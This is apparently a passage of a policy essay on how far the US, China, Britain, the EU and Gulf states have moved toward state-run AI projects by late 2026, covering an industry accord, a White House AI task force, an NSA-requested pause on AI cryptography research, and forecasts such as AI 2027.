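The companies supervise themselves at every layer except the third, where they deal with an auditor instead of the state. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal duties. Amazon and Microsoft, which together owned about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, did not sign. The accord doesn't cover who owns or uses chips, so their absence matters less than it would in an agreement to pool them.

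The accord's signatories accepted that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Vice President JD Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

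Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later. He wrote that many considered AI "bigger than the Industrial Revolution" (ABC News, 2026, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*). Its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary. Vance and Treasury secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). No law gives the force any powers of its own (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

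The force adopted its charter on 15 October, so its 120 days end on 12 February 2027. At that first meeting, according to Stan, it asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, but discussed no new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system through which labs warn the government about breaches and hacks. Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Kupor told Curi that the worst mistake would be to write fixed rules as if knowledge of AI would not change.

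None of these plans would put chips, staff or model weights under government direction. The force could still recommend a national project in February, and its members control much of what one would need. But a government preparing to take over an industry would have little reason to ask it to write its own standards first.

### The pause in cryptography research

The intervention that most resembled a national project concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and state secrets private. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough compute.

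The administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. The New York Times reported that the NSA also wanted any further work confined to a small team in close contact with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the results. Talks between the government and the companies stayed secret for months.

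The companies seem to have cooperated. Anthropic had paused such work in October and Google had almost stopped by November, according to a Reuters report summarised by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*. News of OpenAI's pause came out on 30 November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had stopped.

By early December the NSA was considering more permanent rules. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, people in the AI industry who did sensitive cryptography work might need security clearances, and companies might have to limit what their customers could do to find weaknesses in encryption. The agency would also see important findings first (Constantin, 2026, in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*).

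Together these rules would put one field of private research partly under state direction, because officials would decide who could do it and would see the results before anyone else. If the government applied the same rules to all frontier training, it would have much of a national project without buying any chips. In December 2026, however, the rules were only proposals, and they covered one narrow subject in which the NSA had unusual expertise and an obvious interest. The government's legal power to impose them on unwilling companies was also doubtful, since it cannot normally classify research that it neither owns nor controls.

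The rules might not work for long, either. Constantin's headline quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". OpenAI and Anthropic had each independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption used on the internet, which suggests that a strong foreign lab could do the same. But a delay might be enough for the NSA's purposes, because it would give users more time to switch to newer encryption standards, which the companies said were not affected.

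### China

Chinese leaders use the language of national mobilisation more readily than American ones. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China should use its "new whole-nation system" to become self-reliant in AI. The phrase means concentrating state and private effort on a strategic technology, and the party applies it to many fields. A 2017 plan had already set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

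The policies are less centralised than that language suggests. The party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan called for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips and several other technologies. For AI itself, the main programme is "AI Plus", which aims to spread the technology through industry, science and public services. This is closer to RAND's idea of a diffusion marathon than to a race to build one dominant model.

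The Chinese state spends heavily on computing. Its third national chip fund began in 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) to invest over many years. A separate AI investment fund started in 2025 with 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). Since 2022 a national plan has steered new data centres towards western regions with cheap electricity. But the biggest developers rely mostly on computing capacity they own or rent. In February 2025 the technology company Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years, more than the entire third chip fund.

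China's government controls private developers much more tightly than America's does. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering many kinds of generative AI to the public. In 2025, officials discouraged companies from buying some of Nvidia's chips, and news reports described travel limits on staff at DeepSeek. That November, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had begun to intervene in how SMIC, the country's main chip manufacturer, distributed its scarce output, with Huawei getting priority. This is probably the closest any government is publicly known to have come to allocating chips by order. But officials intervened mainly to support a domestic chip supplier, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others continued to train competing models.

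China would gain more than America from merging its AI companies, because no Chinese company could match OpenAI's compute without the others' chips. No court would stop the Communist Party from ordering a merger. The party may have held back because it decided that competition produces better models, or that AI is less decisive than Xi's language implies. It may also have begun a secret project, but a merger of well-known companies with many customers would be hard to hide for long.

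### Britain, the European Union and the Gulf states

The British government could not direct a large frontier developer without dealing with an American owner, because Google owns London-based DeepMind. Britain's AI Security Institute tests companies' models. Its largest public AI computer in 2025, Isambard-AI in Bristol, had about 5,400 advanced Nvidia chips. That year, the government promised to increase public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. Even if it succeeds, it will have far less compute than OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

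The European Union wants to use public and private money to build up to five AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. The European Commission announced €20 billion for them in February 2025. Companies and researchers would share the sites, so the plan resembles a public utility more than a project with one goal. The EU also regulates general-purpose models, but developers still choose what to train.

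Public ownership goes furthest in the Gulf. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund created the AI company Humain in 2025, and Abu Dhabi's G42, whose backers include one of the emirate's sovereign funds, is building a huge data-centre campus that OpenAI will use. Both states have money, land and energy, and few private AI companies to merge into a national project. But both still depend on American chips and export licences, and much of the compute will run models that American companies own. A state can therefore own data centres without having much control over how the most advanced models are developed.

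The table compares the two countries that had the most advanced developers.

| Sign, as of December 2026 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chips allocated by order | No | Partly, for some domestic and foreign chips |
| Training runs licensed or merged | No, though officials hold up some releases and asked for one field of research to pause | Registration before public release; no known merger |
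| Staff cleared in bulk | No; proposed only for cryptography | No known programme; reported travel limits at one company |
| Weights in state custody | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| A budget in the hundreds of billions a year | No; just over $5 billion for the Genesis Mission | No; large funds, mainly for chips, spent over many years |

### Why Washington has chosen agreements

American officials talk as if AI will determine which country leads the world, yet they have mostly signed agreements with AI companies. At least four explanations are possible, and each leads to different expectations for 2027, though more than one may be true.

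| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials are not convinced | The task force produces standards and coordination, and public spending stays small | Binding limits on training, or hundreds of billions in public money, without a new shock |
| They think partnership is faster | Larger contracts, shared security and cleared teams, while companies stay separate | Officials merge companies that were already cooperating |
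| They are divided or lack the power | Sudden measures, retreats and private requests | Officials agree on a plan, get clear powers from Congress and still prefer voluntary agreements |
| It is too early | Control tightens each time AI becomes more capable | Control stays level or loosens while AI improves quickly |

The case that officials are not convinced rests on how little they have spent and how few rules they have made. On the day of the accord, Trump issued an executive order that applied the word "superintelligence" to every AI system the government uses, and the White House called its summary *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). A president who believed that superintelligence was near would probably not use the word so broadly. But the NSA clearly took the threat to encryption seriously enough to act. Officials may accept that AI threatens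 encryption, for which they have seen specific evidence, without accepting that it will make whole arsenals obsolete.

The second explanation fits the cryptography case best. The NSA needed the companies to stop one kind of work, and they apparently stopped within weeks of being asked. Taking over the companies would have been much slower and might have driven away the people who understood the findings. Clayton wrote afterwards that cooperation between the companies and the government was essential to national security. This approach works only if the companies agree, though Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms did not lead to a takeover either.

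Divisions within the government explain the reversals. Curi reported that Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, while Sacks and Michael were wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition. A government split this way might well impose controls on Anthropic's models in June and lift them the same month, or stop models in secret while praising self-policing in public. Kupor disputed this and insisted that everyone agreed with the president that "we need to win". Officials may all share that goal, but they disagree about how to reach it.

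Officials also lack the legal power to merge the labs, and buying them has become more expensive. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. At that valuation, and with OpenAI at $1.4 trillion, buying both companies would cost more than a tenth of American GDP.

A shortage of technical staff is another limit. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the top models thoroughly. Even an agency that can test a few models might not be able to manage the work of several thousand researchers.

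China's Communist Party has the legal power that Washington lacks, and more reason to pool scarce chips, but it has also left the country's developers separate. Lack of power therefore cannot be the only reason governments have held back. China's choice fits better with the view that competition between companies works well, or with doubt that a single model will be decisive.

The explanation that it is too early is the hardest to disprove. In the American nuclear programme, more than two years passed between Einstein's letter and the full effort. In 2026 Washington seemed to get steadily more involved, moving from testing agreements in May to export controls in June, a task force in October and a pause in cryptography research by the end of the year. But the September accord gave the companies more responsibility for policing themselves just after a series of alarming incidents, which is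 the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

Divisions among officials and a preference for partnership with companies together explain the American record better than either of the other two explanations. Most officials want the companies to move fast, some want more control, and officials have so far got what they most urgently needed by asking. If this is right, the most likely cause of a change would be a company refusing a request that officials considered vital, while the president's advisers agreed on how to respond.

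### What forecasters expected

Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project by 2027 or 2028 had not failed by December 2026, because most of the period was still to come. Suppose someone gave a 50 per cent chance to a project starting between July 2026 and December 2028, with every month equally likely. If no project has begun by the end of 2026, six of the 30 months have passed. The original chance of a project starting in the remaining 24 months was 0.5 × 24/30 = 0.4, and the original chance of none starting in the first six was 0.9. The estimate should therefore fall only to 0.4/0.9, or about 44 per cent. Someone who expected the decision to come early in the period should lower their estimate by more.

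*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, is more detailed and so easier to check. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent. In mid-2026 China's leaders commit to a national effort. They bring the country's leading researchers together under DeepCent and start building a giant, heavily guarded data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The group soon uses nearly half of China's AI compute, and more than 80 per cent of new chips go to the site.

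The American government moves more slowly in the scenario. Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models in early 2027. Some of the president's advisers want to nationalise the company, but he demands better security instead, and military and intelligence staff join its security team. In only one of the two endings, the president consolidates the industry by using the Defense Production Act to shut down rival projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's compute rises from 20 to 50 per cent. It stays a private company, with officials on a committee that oversees it.

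The Chinese part of the forecast had not visibly happened by December 2026, several months after the date in the scenario. The American part was not yet due. Kokotajlo and his colleagues offered the scenario as one plausible future, and some of them expected AI to develop more slowly, so the missed date in China is stronger evidence against the scenario than against their general view.

The American record to the end of 2026 fits two different forecasts, so it is hard to learn much from it. In *AI 2027*, Washington believes that AI will be decisive and considers a takeover, but still chooses partnership for most of the following year. The Cairo Review also expects partnership, but doubts that there will be a takeover at all. The forecasts differ on what happens if a rival steals a leading model or a company loses control of one, and the incidents of 2026 were apparently not serious enough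 to settle the question.

A $2 trillion valuation for Anthropic would make little sense if investors thought the government was likely to confiscate the company. It would make more sense if they expected a takeover at the market price, because the Constitution would then protect most of their money. High valuations are therefore evidence against the seizure without compensation that Ackerman wants, but much weaker evidence against a national project that compensates shareholders or lets them keep their shares.
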